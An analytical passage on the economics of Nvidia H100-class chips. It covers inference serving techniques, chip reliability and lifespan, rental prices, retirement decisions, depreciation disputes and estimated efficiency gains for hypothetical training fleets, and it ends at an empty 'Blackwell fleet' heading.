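Reading from memory takes the H200s about 200 times as long as the arithmetic, so the B200s' faster arithmetic barely helps a single user, and their lead shrinks to the ratio of memory speeds. The H100 has slower memory than the H200, and a B200 reads 2.4 times as fast as an H100. The B200's lead in arithmetic is much larger, since its four-bit units run at about 4.5 times the H100's eight-bit rate.

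Real systems are much slower than these limits because starting and synchronizing many small programs also takes time. Memory speed is also not the only limit when a chip serves many users. The H200's memory is 43% faster than the H100's, but SemiAnalysis measured only 7–11% more tokens per chip on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

### Larger batches

If many users share each read of the weights, the chip does more arithmetic per byte. An H100 can do about 590 eight-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte. With eight-bit weights, each request needs two operations per byte, so a dense model can serve about 295 requests at once before arithmetic becomes the limit. A mixture-of-experts model needs far more requests to reach that limit. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, so each expert gets one token for every 32 requests on average, and the batch would need about 9,400 requests.

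Even much smaller batches greatly increase a chip's output. AIMultiple, a technology research firm, ran the smaller gpt-oss-20b on an H100. The chip produced 237 tokens per second when handling one request at a time and 2,121 when handling 16, nine times as many, while each user's speed fell from 237 to 133. For the 120-billion-parameter version, SemiAnalysis' *gpt-oss 120B — B200 vs H100 Performance per Dollar* puts an H100's cost at $0.44 per million tokens with about eight simultaneous requests and $0.12 with about 64. Each user's speed drops from 216 to 117 tokens per second. An owner whose users accept roughly half the speed gets 3.5 times as much work from the chip.

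### Making room in memory

Memory often limits batch size before arithmetic does. For each request, the chip keeps an attention cache (or KV cache), which holds the data attention needs about each earlier token. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) puts the cache at roughly 500 megabytes for 8,192 tokens in DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model with DeepSeek-V3's design. At that rate, a request with 100,000 tokens would need about 6 gigabytes. The table shows how many such requests fit on an eight-chip server, ignoring other uses of memory.

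| | Eight H100s (640 GB) | Eight H200s (1,128 GB) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eight-bit weights | weights don't fit | 74 |
| Four-bit weights | 46 | 126 |
| Four-bit weights and a cache half the size | 92 | 252 |

**Four-bit weights.** An H100 can store weights in four bits and unpack them just before multiplying. This saves memory and the time spent reading weights, but it doesn't reduce arithmetic, so it helps little when the chip is processing prompts or running very large batches. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b with four-bit weights, which is why the model fits on one H100. In SemiAnalysis' *Running gpt-oss-120b on H100*, throughput peaks at 10,284 tokens per second per chip, counting prompt tokens. This result shows that the method works on Hopper chips, but not how much faster it is than eight-bit weights. Nvidia says its four-bit version of Nemotron 3 Ultra also runs on Hopper, but the speedup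 it advertises, up to five times over BF16, is for Blackwell.

**Smaller caches.** Storing cached values in eight bits instead of 16 doubles the number of requests that fit in memory and halves the time the chip spends reading the cache at each step. Wizwand's *Text Generation Throughput on 64K Serving Scenario (Single H100 GPU)*, a collection of published results, lists a gain from 200 to 300 tokens per second for gpt-oss-120b and from 500 to 800 for a version cut down to 88 billion parameters. These figures are rounded to the nearest hundred, so the first gain especially could be much smaller or larger than 50%.

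Sparse attention, which looks at only part of the earlier text, reduces the reading further. LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* reports that DeepSeek-V4-Flash, handling a single request on four H200s, wrote 266 tokens per second with 4,000 tokens of context and 240 with 900,000. LMSYS helps develop the serving software it tested. The software can also move inactive parts of the cache to the server's ordinary memory, which raised throughput by up to three times, but LMSYS measured that on newer B200s.

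### Writing several tokens per read

Speculative decoding uses spare arithmetic to reduce the number of reads. It works like this:

1. A small model, or an extra prediction layer in the main model, quickly guesses the next few tokens.
2. The main model checks all the guesses in one pass, reading its weights once.
3. It keeps the guesses up to the first wrong one, replaces that one with its own choice, and continues from there.

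On DeepSeek-V4, LMSYS got about 2.5 tokens per pass. If, for example, guessing and checking tokens makes each pass take 1.25 times as long, the model generates text twice as fast. Patel and colleagues found gains on every type of chip they tested, with no significant loss of accuracy on DeepSeek R1.

Speculative decoding helps less in large batches, because the chip has less spare computing capacity for checking guesses. With mixture-of-experts models, small batches can also be a problem, because the guessed tokens may go to different experts and the chip then has to read more weights. The savings are largest when each user needs a high speed. On a GB300 at 150 tokens per second per user, speculative decoding cut the cost of DeepSeek R1 from $2.35 to $0.11 per million tokens. Without it, a chip can presumably reach that speed only with very small batches. An owner of H100s who runs large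 overnight batches is unlikely to see similar savings.

### Separate machines for reading and writing

When the same chips process prompts and generate answers, each new prompt interrupts the answers in progress. Operators can instead process prompts on one group of machines and generate answers on another, and choose the batch size and number of machines for each group. The first group then has to send the cache it computed from the prompt to the second. For an 8,192-token prompt to DeepSeek R1, the cache is 500 megabytes and takes about 10 milliseconds to send over a 400-gigabit-per-second link.

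Large operators often also spread the experts over many servers. When DeepSeek R1 runs on 64 chips instead of eight, each chip stores four experts per layer instead of 32, which leaves more room for caches. Each expert also processes more tokens each time its weights are read from memory. On H100s, however, the tokens then have to cross the slower network between servers, while a GB200 or GB300 rack connects 72 chips by NVLink.

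Patel and colleagues found that separate machines beat shared ones at almost every response speed in their main DeepSeek comparison. They estimated that a provider using these methods on H200s could generate a million tokens of DeepSeek R1 output for no more than $2.96, at about 35 tokens per second per user. One provider was charging $5.40 at the time. The estimate assumes the chips are always busy.

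### How much tuning is left

InferenceX, the SemiAnalysis benchmark behind many of these figures, repeats its tests as software improves. Nvidia provides access to chips and helps with the tuning, so the results come from well-configured systems. DeepSeek R1's speed on a single H200 server with Nvidia's software did not change between October 2025 and February 2026. Patel and colleagues explain that it was already close to the theoretical limit for that workload. Over the same period, throughput on B200s with another serving program doubled at some response speeds.

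Other Blackwell results also improved quickly. The Decoder reports a 2.7-fold gain on DeepSeek R1 in six months on the same GB300 hardware. Hopper did improve on gpt-oss-120b with successive versions of vLLM, a widely used open serving program. H100 owners can therefore still gain by adopting methods their service doesn't yet use, but a well-tuned service for an established model may gain little from further updates.

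### Ornn's comparison of rented chips

Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, published on September 7, 2026, argues that older chips can stay competitive for open models. It divides each chip's hourly rent on September 1 by the number of tokens the chip can write in an hour, using published speed tests:

cost per million output tokens = rent per hour × 1,000,000 / (tokens per second × 3,600)

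In the full-use case, the chip always runs at its maximum throughput. The base case uses speeds from tests that resemble a live service where such tests exist, and scaled-down estimates elsewhere.

| Chip | Llama 2 70B (dense), full use | gpt-oss-120b (MoE), full use | gpt-oss-120b, base case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | $0.28 | $0.12 | $0.29 |
| H100 | $0.26 | $0.27 | $0.64 |
| H200 | $0.32 | $0.35 | $0.98 |
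| B200 | $0.16 | $0.15 | $0.47 |

The A100, Hopper's predecessor, is the cheapest chip for running gpt-oss-120b and the H200 is the most expensive, so Ornn concludes that self-hosting reverses the usual ranking. The reversal is incomplete, because the newer B200 is much cheaper than the H100 for both models in Ornn's table.

The A100's lead over the H100 is also doubtful. The two chips' speeds on gpt-oss-120b come from third-party tests with different set-ups, and Ornn estimated the A100's speed on the dense model. An A100 with 80 gigabytes reads memory about 60% as fast as an H100. If memory speed were the only limit, the A100's rent would have to be about 27% of the H100's for it to cost $0.12 against the H100's $0.27. The H200's position is odd too, since SemiAnalysis found it 2–7% cheaper per token than the H100 on the same model, using owners' costs instead of rents.

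Ornn sells data on computing prices, including the rental index used in this calculation. The results are proportional to rent, which varies. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a median advertised price of $3.53 an hour in mid-October, which would make every H100 token 29% more expensive than the $2.74 transaction price would. I trust the study's broad claim, that old chips can serve small sparse models cheaply when nobody is waiting, more than its ranking of individual chips.

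### Where old chips fall behind

The table shows how many more tokens per dollar Blackwell chips deliver than H100s. The first row follows from Ornn's rental figures, and the others come from SemiAnalysis, which uses the cost of owning the chips. The Qwen result is from *Qwen3.5 397B on AgentX*.

| Model and conditions | Blackwell advantage per dollar |
| --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-120b, full use, no speed requirement | 1.8 |
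| gpt-oss-120b, 117 tokens per second per user | 4.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, 216 tokens per second per user | 5.2 |
| DeepSeek R1, 40 tokens per second per user | 9.7 |
| DeepSeek R1, 116 tokens per second per user | 65 |
| Qwen3.5 397B, long coding sessions | 12 |

**Fast responses.** The gap on DeepSeek R1 grows almost sevenfold as speed rises from 40 to 116 tokens per second, probably because H100s can reach the higher speed only with tiny batches. Older chips have less trouble when responses can be slow. In a May 2026 test listed by Nvidia, H200s running DeepSeek-V4-Pro processed about 1,050 tokens per second per chip, but each user got only about eight tokens per second. That is fast enough for processing documents in bulk but too slow for most chat services.

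**Long contexts.** Coding agents work in long sessions, and most of each prompt repeats earlier text. A server that still has the cache for that text doesn't have to process it again, so memory capacity matters even more than usual. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) replayed recorded sessions from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In tests with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, where half of the prompts were longer than 88,000 tokens, H200s were competitive with B200s per dollar when few sessions ran at once. With many sessions, the H200s ran out of memory, and moving caches to the server's ordinary memory made users wait too long.

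Ornn counts long-running agents among the workloads that suit old chips, because these agents tolerate delays. These results suggest that tolerating delays isn't enough to make agents suitable for old chips if they also need long contexts. The gap between old and new chips is wider where electricity is the limit. *AA-AgentPerf and the Infrastructure Bottleneck* (Vaughan, 2026) cites a benchmark of coding agents in which a megawatt of H200s supported 2,594 agents and a megawatt of GB300s supported 61,354.

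**Very large models.** Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, takes up 1.4 terabytes. imec's *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* (2026) found that this left no room for caches even on eight B200s. The weights alone would need three H100 servers. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* reports that nobody had written the specially tuned programs Hopper needs for the model, so writing them could close part of the gap with newer chips. Choosing a smaller model reduces quality. In imec's tests, a model that fits on one GPU solved about a third of 64 coding tasks, while Kimi K3 solved 86%.

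H100-class chips are best suited to small or medium-sized models, short contexts and work that can wait, such as processing documents, labelling data or generating short practice answers for reinforcement learning. An owner who also has Blackwell chips may do better by running demanding services on the Blackwell chips and training on the H100s. SemiAnalysis measured eight times as many tokens per chip on a GB200 as on an H100 for gpt-oss-120b at 113 tokens per second per user. In Nvidia's training benchmarks, Blackwell was only 2.2 to 3.2 times as fast as Hopper. One GB200 could therefore take over the serving work of eight H100s, which could then do as much training as 2.5 to 3.6 Blackwell chips.

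## How long H100-class chips stay worth running

Nvidia released the H100 in September 2022, and sales of H100-class chips peaked two years later, so many of them are only about two years old. Retiring them later is another way to get more computing from them. A chip's physical life is how long it works, and its economic life is how long it earns more than it costs to run. Its accounting life is the number of years over which the owner spreads its purchase price in the accounts. People arguing about AI chips often use evidence about one of these lifespans to support a claim about another.

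### Interruptions and replacements

A widely repeated claim is that AI chips physically last only one to three years. In 2024, Tom's Hardware reported that a chip in a cloud data centre, busy 60–70% of the time, would last one or two years, or three at most. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traced the claim to a social media post by an anonymous investor quoting an unnamed Google architect. The quotation probably came from a service that pays industry insiders for interviews.

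TrendForce (2024) relayed the claim together with figures from Meta's training of Llama 3 405B. The original paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), reports that the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. Meta blames faulty GPUs for 148 of the stops and GPU memory for another 72. (The paper gives the first group as 30.1% of the total, but 148 of 419 is 35%.) Scaled up to a year, the two groups come to

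220/16,384 × 365/54 = 9.1% of the chips

Even if each of those stops had destroyed a chip, about three quarters of the chips would still be working after three years and 56% after six.

Most of the interruptions probably destroyed no hardware. An error in one chip stops the whole run even if the chip is undamaged, and a reset or server restart clears many errors. Automation handled all but three of the interruptions without significant manual work, but it may sometimes have moved the run to a spare server and left a broken chip for later repair. The number of replacements could therefore be anywhere between zero and a few hundred.

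Interruption rates also vary too much to be used to measure wear. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) reports that one of Meta's clusters had between about 2.5 and 17.5 failures per 1,000 server-days at different times within a year. A driver bug caused most failures in late 2023, and bad network links on a few servers caused a spike the following summer. Llama 3's rate works out to 3.8 interruptions per 1,000 server-days. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports a rate of 2.3 for a later job on about 32,000 GPUs.

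Counts of how many chips were actually replaced are rare. The best come from *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025), which studied Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois.

| | A100 | H100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | 448 | 608 |
| Days observed | 895 | 146 |
| Critical errors | 14,821 | 1,821 |
| Chips replaced | 4 | 2 |
| Replacements per year | 0.4% | 0.8% |

Thousands of errors led to six replacements. Two events are too few to give a precise rate for the H100s, but if failures are random, the 95% range is roughly 0.1% to 3% a year. The top of that range is a third of the Llama 3 figure.

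Delta's results may overstate how reliable H100s are. Its H100s were busy only 41% of the time, and liquid cooling kept them at 37°C on average. Each also shares a module with an Nvidia processor, which may make them more reliable than ordinary H100s. The counts leave out chips that failed in testing before the system opened to users. In an earlier version of the paper, Cui and colleagues found that uncorrectable memory errors had affected six of 848 GPUs, or 0.7%, mostly during testing, and that the operators had probably replaced them.

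Memory is the part of an H100 most likely to limit its physical life. When a row of memory fails, the chip substitutes a spare row at the next reset. The H100 has the same 512 spare rows as the A100 but 2.4 times as much memory, and on the Delta supercomputer the substitution failed eight times on H100s and never on A100s. Cui and colleagues found no clear upward trend in the A100s' error rates over two and a half years, but that is too short to rule out wear in a chip's fifth or sixth year.

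Older chips provide some evidence about those later years. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyses 19,319 GPUs from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. About 22% of them had at least one serious failure, either an uncorrectable memory error or a lost connection to the server. Chips at the top of each cabinet failed more often than those at the bottom because the cooling air reached them last and they ran hotter. Goedecke reads an earlier study as showing that more than 95% of the chips in the bottom section survived for three years.

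Owners have usually kept their chips for much longer than three years.

| Machines | Start | End |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft's K80, P100 and P40 machines | oldest offered from 2016 | 2023 |
| Microsoft's V100 machines | chip released in 2017 | September 2025 to June 2026, depending on region |
| Summit, a US supercomputer with V100s | 2018 | 2024 |
| Amazon's A100 servers | chip released in 2020 | none retired by February 2026, according to its cloud chief |

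Many chips were younger than these dates suggest, because owners keep buying a model for years after its release. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that GPUs at Jean Zay, a French supercomputer, do intensive work for five to six years, in use 85–94% of the time, and then lighter work for several more years.

Microsoft's main stated reason for retiring the K80, P100 and P40 is that newer chips do the same jobs faster, which usually makes them cheaper overall. A well-cooled H100 will probably work for at least six years, so its owner is more likely to switch it off because it is no longer profitable to run than because it has broken.

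### What an H100 earns

Rental prices are the best guide to an H100's earnings. They also apply to owners who use their own chips, since those who switched one off would have to rent another to do the same work. The table shows the middle half of one-year contract prices, from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*.

| Period | Price per chip-hour |
| --- | --- |
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 |
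| First quarter of 2024 | $2.50–3.10 |
| First quarter of 2025 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 |

The midpoint fell 44% between early 2023 and October 2025, to $1.70, then rose 38% in five months. SemiAnalysis reports that by spring 2026, some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the price they had agreed to two or three years earlier.

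Ornn's index of hourly H100 rents, which isn't directly comparable with one-year contracts, reached $3.28 on September 7, 2026, up from $2.69 a month earlier, according to 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, an article on a Korean news site. EconoTimes put transactions at $2.74 by mid-October. Old chips were earning far more than at the 2025 low, but a single month's price is a poor basis for a long-term plan.

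Chips older than the H100 are still in demand. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports that in August 2026 CoreWeave disclosed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after the A100's launch. The chips won't necessarily have been used for nine years by then, because Nvidia kept making A100s until 2024. The article doesn't give the contract's price or size. If H100s stayed in demand for as long after their launch, they would still have customers in 2031.

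### When to switch a chip off

The purchase price doesn't affect this decision, because the owner has already spent it. Leaving aside resale value, a chip is worth running while

rent × share of hours rented > electricity + space + upkeep

An H100 is rated at 700 watts. Suppose it takes 1.4 kilowatts with its share of the server, network and cooling, and that electricity costs $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, the price the cloud company WhiteFiber uses in its model. Suppose also that space costs $150 a month per kilowatt, and that network and upkeep cost $0.15 an hour.

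| Cost | Calculation | Per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity | 1.4 × $0.10 | $0.14 |
| Space | 1.4 × $150 / 730 hours | $0.29 |
| Network and upkeep | assumed | $0.15 |
| Total | | $0.58 |

If customers rent the chip for 80% of all hours, a rent of about $0.73 an hour ($0.58/0.80) covers these costs. At October's rent of $2.74, the chip earns $2.19 an hour averaged over all hours, which leaves $1.61 after these costs. Even at the 2025 low of $1.70, it would leave $0.78.

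Between early 2023 and October 2025, rents for one-year contracts fell by about 21% a year. At that pace, an hourly rent of $2.74 would fall to $0.73 in 2032, or in 2029 if rents fell by 40% a year.

Owners could sell old chips instead of running them, but resale prices are low. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) reports eBay prices of $60 for V100s and $1,900 for A100s in March 2026. An owner who keeps a $1,900 chip for one more year gives up at most $0.22 an hour in resale value.

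When capital is scarce, older chips stay worth running longer because replacing them costs more. A new chip has to cover its purchase price as well as its running costs. *CEO-DC* (2025) lists a B200 at $44,250 on release. Spread over five years, that price comes to $1.33 an hour if capital costs 10% a year and $1.69 if it costs 20%. SemiAnalysis equates 50 megawatts with about 24,000 GB300s, or 2.1 kilowatts each. If a B200 needs as much, its running costs are about $0.79 an hour, which brings its full hourly cost to $2.12 with capital at 10% and $2.48 at 20%.

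Replacing an H100 with a B200 therefore saves money only if the B200 does at least 3.7 times as much work with capital at 10%, or 4.3 times as much with capital at 20%. In Nvidia's training benchmarks, Blackwell does at most 3.2 times as much, so H100s used for training are worth keeping. By the same rule, H100s that serve demanding models are worth replacing where a newer chip can do the work of eight. An owner who can't raise the money at all keeps the H100 in service until it no longer covers its running costs.

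### When an old chip blocks a new one

The calculation changes if a site has no spare power. Newer chips do more work per watt. For example, *Otus Supercomputer* (2025) lists an A100 at 312 TFLOP/s and 400 watts, and an H100 at 989 TFLOP/s and 700 watts. Replacing one with the other gives 1.8 times as much arithmetic for the same power. An owner who can buy new chips but has nowhere to plug them in should compare earnings per kilowatt:

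replace if (new earnings − new running costs − new capital cost) / new power > (old earnings − old running costs) / old power

The table applies this rule to Ornn's September 7 rents of $3.28 for an H100 and $6.75 for a B200, with the same assumptions as before.

| Per hour | Installed H100 | New B200, capital at 10% | New B200, capital at 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earnings | $2.62 | $5.40 | $5.40 |
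| Running costs | $0.58 | $0.79 | $0.79 |
| Purchase price, over five years | none | $1.33 | $1.69 |
| Left over per chip | $2.04 | $3.28 | $2.92 |
| Left over per kilowatt | $1.46 | $1.56 | $1.39 |

With capital at 10%, replacing the H100 pays slightly better than keeping it. With capital at 20%, keeping it pays better, and the break-even point is about 16%. The lowest rent that justifies keeping an H100 shows how much the power limit matters:

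| Situation | Lowest rent |
| --- | --- |
| Spare power at the site | $0.73 |
| No spare power, capital at 10% | $3.46 |
| No spare power, capital at 20% | $3.16 |
| No spare power, but no money for new chips or none for sale | $0.73 |

A power shortage can therefore end an H100's economic life years early, but a lack of capital extends it. Goedecke also argues, without calculations, that a provider short of cash can keep running chips that a richer one would replace.

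The September result is close and could easily reverse. The B200's price leaves out the rest of the server and the network. If the full cost were $60,000 per chip, the H100 would be the better choice even with capital at 10%. If H100 rents were $2.74 and B200 rents were still $6.75, the B200 would be the better choice in both columns. The table also covers only one hour at September's rents, while the owner of a new chip has to count on five years of rent.

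A power shortage elsewhere can keep H100s worth running for longer. If other companies can't get electricity for new data centres, fewer new chips come into use, and rents for installed chips rise. Some sites can't replace H100s with newer chips, since a hall built for H100 servers may be unable to power or cool a 125-kilowatt rack of GB200s. A power shortage therefore shortens the life of H100s mainly at sites that can house newer chips and whose owners already have them or can get them soon.

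### The dispute over depreciation

When a company buys a chip, it doesn't subtract the whole price from that year's profit. It spreads the price over the chip's expected life, which accountants call depreciation. theCUBE Research's *Resetting GPU Depreciation* gives these periods for servers as of 2025:

| Company | Years |
| --- | --- |
| Alphabet | 6 |
| Microsoft | 6 |
| Amazon | 5 or 6 |
| CoreWeave | 6 |
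| Lambda | 5 |
| Nebius | 4 |

The figures for Amazon and Microsoft are uncertain. theCUBE Research gives six years for Amazon in a chart but five in the text, and says Microsoft's annual report gives only a range of two to six years for its equipment. The three largest cloud companies all used schedules of three or four years in 2019 and lengthened them before most of their AI spending.

In November 2025, the investor Michael Burry accused the largest cloud companies of stretching these schedules to inflate their profits. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, according to Tom's Hardware. He argues that because Nvidia now brings out a new design about every year, a chip may lose most of its value well before its sixth year, even if it still works.

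CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, replied that a batch of H100s had come off contract and found a new customer at 95% of the original price. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that A100s sold six years earlier were still running at full utilization. Both companies benefit if investors believe that chips last, and Burry, a short seller, may benefit if they don't. Kress didn't say how much the A100s earn, and a fully used chip can earn very little. Intrator's example is more relevant, but it covers only one batch.

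*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) offers another defence, that a new data centre typically earns back its cost within a few quarters. The payback time depends heavily on rents. With the running costs above, an H100 bought at the $33,000 listed in *CEO-DC* would pay for itself in 1.8 years at September 2026 rents, but in 4.8 years at the October 2025 low. Burry made his accusation a month after that low, when a six-year schedule looked much riskier than it did by autumn 2026.

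Second-hand prices partly support both sides. By March 2026, A100s on eBay had lost 84% of their original price. A six-year depreciation schedule would value a chip bought five years earlier at 17% of its original price, close to the 16% that remained. It would value a chip bought three years earlier at 50%, which is far too high if the owner had to sell. However, a chip with a paying customer is worth more than one sold on its own on eBay.

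Rents so far in 2026 have supported the longer schedules, but those rents reflect a shortage that could end. theCUBE Research expects the large companies to settle on five-year schedules.

A longer schedule adds no computing. Take the same $33,000 H100:

| | Four-year schedule | Six-year schedule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly depreciation, years 1–4 | $8,250 | $5,500 |
| Yearly depreciation, years 5–6 | $0 | $5,500 |
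| Total | $33,000 | $33,000 |

The six-year depreciation schedule raises reported profit by $2,750 in each of the first four years and lowers it by $5,500 in each of the last two. It doesn't change the chip's price or the work the chip does. An owner can run a chip for years after its book value reaches zero, or scrap it early and record a loss. Higher reported profits might make it easier to borrow money for new chips, but the added computing would come from those chips, not the ones already installed.

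### How much later retirement adds to a fleet

If a fleet's capacity doubles every year, it had an eighth of today's capacity three years ago, so chips over three years old can make up at most an eighth of it now. Keeping them instead of scrapping them at three years therefore raises capacity by at most a seventh, or about 14%.

More generally, if purchases of computing power grow by a factor g each year and the owner retires every chip after L years, the size of the fleet is proportional to

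1 − g^(−L)

The table compares retirement after six years with retirement after four.

| Yearly growth | Share over three years old, with retirement at six | Extra capacity from retiring at six, not four |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.6 times (the world's recent rate) | 5% | 2% |
| 2 times | 11% | 5% |
| 1.4 times | 27% | 17% |
| None (equal purchases every year) | 50% | 50% |

The last row follows from counting, since the fleet then holds six years of purchases instead of four. In a fast-growing fleet, old chips are few and slow compared with the new ones, so even running them for much longer adds little computing.

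If purchases stop, the chips' retirement age determines how fast the fleet shrinks. The next table shows the capacity left after the last purchase for a fleet that had been doubling every year, ignoring breakdowns.

| Years after the last purchase | Retirement at four years | Retirement at six years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 93% | 98% |
| 2 | 80% | 95% |
| 3 | 53% | 89% |
| 4 | 0% | 76% |
| 5 | 0% | 51% |
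| 6 | 0% | 0% |

The two fleets differ little in the first two years, because most of the chips are new when purchases stop. Over the whole period, the fleet with the later retirement age does as much work as the original fleet would in 4.7 years, compared with 2.8 years for the other. Breakdowns at 1% a year would barely change these totals. An owner in this position would probably keep the chips beyond six years, since there would be nothing newer to replace them with.

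If the world's AI computing capacity keeps growing by a factor of 2.6 a year, the share from H100-class chips will fall from 13% in mid-2026 to about 2% by mid-2028. Retiring all of them then would remove less capacity than the world adds in a month. If capacity grows by a factor of 1.4 a year instead, their share in mid-2028 would still be about 7%. An owner that has only H100s and can't afford new chips would lose its whole fleet by retiring them early.

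## The size of the combined gain

An owner of H100s can gain much less training from the same chips than the product of every method's headline figures. One example is a fleet that trains dense models in BF16 at 35% MFU and 70% goodput. By those figures, FP8 doubles the peak rate, and four-bit arithmetic doubles it again. Better software raises MFU to 50% and goodput to 90%. An MoE reaches the same loss with a seventh of the FLOP, and a chip that retires after six years instead of four does 50% more work. The product is 77, but several of the assumptions behind it are wrong for real H100s, and correcting them one at a time leaves about a ninth of the total.

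| Correction | Change | Product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (headline figures) | 2 × 2 × 1.43 × 1.29 × 7 × 1.5 | 77 |
| H100s have no four-bit arithmetic units | a factor of 2 drops out | 39 |
| A longer life adds years but no speed | the factor of 1.5 drops out | 26 |
| FP8 speeds up only part of a training step | 2 becomes 1.4 | 18 |
| An MoE does fewer useful operations per second | 7 becomes 3.3 | 8.5 |

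The last correction is the largest because, at the speeds in Nvidia's H100 benchmarks, cutting FLOP sevenfold cuts chip-hours only 3.3-fold. Keeping chips in service longer can't add to the gain yet, since even the oldest H100s are just over four years old.

### Which gains multiply

A fleet's delivered FLOP is a product of several factors, but changing one factor usually changes another, so multiplying the separate gains can give the wrong total. When Sarkar and colleagues searched for the best model for a cluster of B200s, the design with the lowest predicted loss wasn't the one that got the most useful FLOP out of the chips.

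Two gains can safely be multiplied when the second was measured on a system that already had the first. FP8 after tuning meets this condition, because the 1.4-fold speedup comes from Nvidia's dense runs, which already had an MFU of about 54% in BF16. A fleet at 35% MFU spends more of each step on things other than multiplication, so FP8 would probably help it less until its software was tuned. The goodput gain can be multiplied by both, because the time lost to a failure doesn't depend much on how fast the chips were calculating before it.

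An owner who also serves models can multiply the training gain by moving chips from serving to training. If better serving software frees enough chips to make the training fleet 1.5 times as large, a 2.6-fold gain in training becomes a 3.9-fold gain.

Other gains overlap. Zhang and colleagues' 12.5% gain from four-bit storage already shows up as higher MFU, so an owner who reaches 50% MFU this way can't count it again. Giving work to chips that have no job adds chip-hours, but this is a separate gain only if the owner's goodput figure leaves out the time between jobs. FP8 speeds up an MoE on H100s by about 15% at best, so multiplying the dense model's 1.4-fold speedup by the MoE's full saving in FLOP overstates the combined gain.

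### A late adopter

Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s, about a fifteenth of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. All the chips are always assigned to jobs that pretrain dense models in BF16. The figures in the table are assumptions about this imaginary fleet, but the ranges come from results on real fleets.

| Factor | Before | After | Gain | Range for the gain |
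| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MFU in BF16 | 35% | 50% (41–54%) | 1.43 | 1.17–1.54 |
| Switch to FP8 | BF16 | FP8 | 1.40 | 1.30–1.50 |
| Goodput | 70% | 90% (85–96%) | 1.29 | 1.21–1.37 |
| All three | | | 2.6 | 1.8–3.2 |

The MFU range runs from Meta's result with Llama 3 405B to Nvidia's best BF16 benchmark result, and the top of the goodput range is CoreWeave's advertised maximum. The combined gain would be 1.8 or 3.2 only if all three factors were at the same end of their ranges.

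Before these gains, this fleet would need 48 days for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and afterwards it would need 19. The largest training runs have probably now passed that size, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

The combined gain of 2.6 is calculated as if FP8 were lossless. If DeepSeek's loss gap of up to 0.25% is real, closing it takes extra compute, which reduces the gain. The gain drops to 2.3 if the slope (the rate at which loss falls as compute grows) is 0.02, and to 2.0 if it is 0.01.

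Switching to an MoE changes the calculation, because the speed of the dense model no longer matters. It is safer to start again from useful operations per second. The fleet began at 346 TFLOP/s per chip. Suppose its MoE runs at 325, a little below Nvidia's 368 for DeepSeek-V3, and that the MoE needs a seventh of the FLOP:

7 × 325/346 × 0.90/0.70 = 8.5

After all the tuning, each chip would do slightly fewer useful operations per second than at the start. MFU, measured against the BF16 peak, would fall from 35% to 33%, but the fleet would still do as much work as 8.5 untuned fleets of the same size.

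The factor of 7 from sparsity is the least certain number here. Tian and colleagues tested it near 10²² FLOP, while this fleet delivers about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP a month before any improvement. Extended to that scale, their formula gives about 17, but under Sarkar and colleagues' scaling law the factor could be lower than 7. It seems safe to assume that sparsity gives a gain of several times, but there is little basis for choosing between a total gain of 5 times and one of 14.

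### An advanced developer

A second company also owns 100,000 H100s, but already trains MoE models in FP8 at 45% MFU and 85% goodput. The 45% must be a share of the BF16 peak, because 45% of the FP8 peak would be 890 TFLOP/s per chip, more than Nvidia gets from its best dense model.

| Factor | Before | After | Gain | Range for the gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MFU, against the BF16 peak | 45% | 52% (45–55%) | 1.16 | 1.00–1.22 |
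| Switch to FP8 | already done | | 1 | |
| Switch to an MoE | already done | | 1 | |
| Goodput | 85% | 95% (90–96%) | 1.12 | 1.06–1.13 |
| All four | | | 1.3 | 1.06–1.4 |

Even a factor of 1.3 may be too high. At 45%, the developer is already a fifth faster than Nvidia's H100 benchmark for DeepSeek-V3, so it isn't clear that it could reach 52%. A more typical starting point might be DeepSeek's own run, which works out to about 343 TFLOP/s per chip. A developer at that speed who matched Nvidia's 368 TFLOP/s and made the same improvement in goodput would gain a factor of 1.2.

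Gains this small are also hard to predict. Sarkar and colleagues checked their model of training speed against real runs, and its average error in MFU was below 15% in each set of tests. That is good for choosing between designs, but a 15% error would be about as large as the whole improvement from 45% to 52%.

Most of the late adopter's 8.5-fold gain is catching up. By the end, its chips deliver about 290 TFLOP/s averaged over all hours (325 × 0.90), which is still less than the roughly 380 TFLOP/s at which the advanced developer starts.

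### A Blackwell fleet

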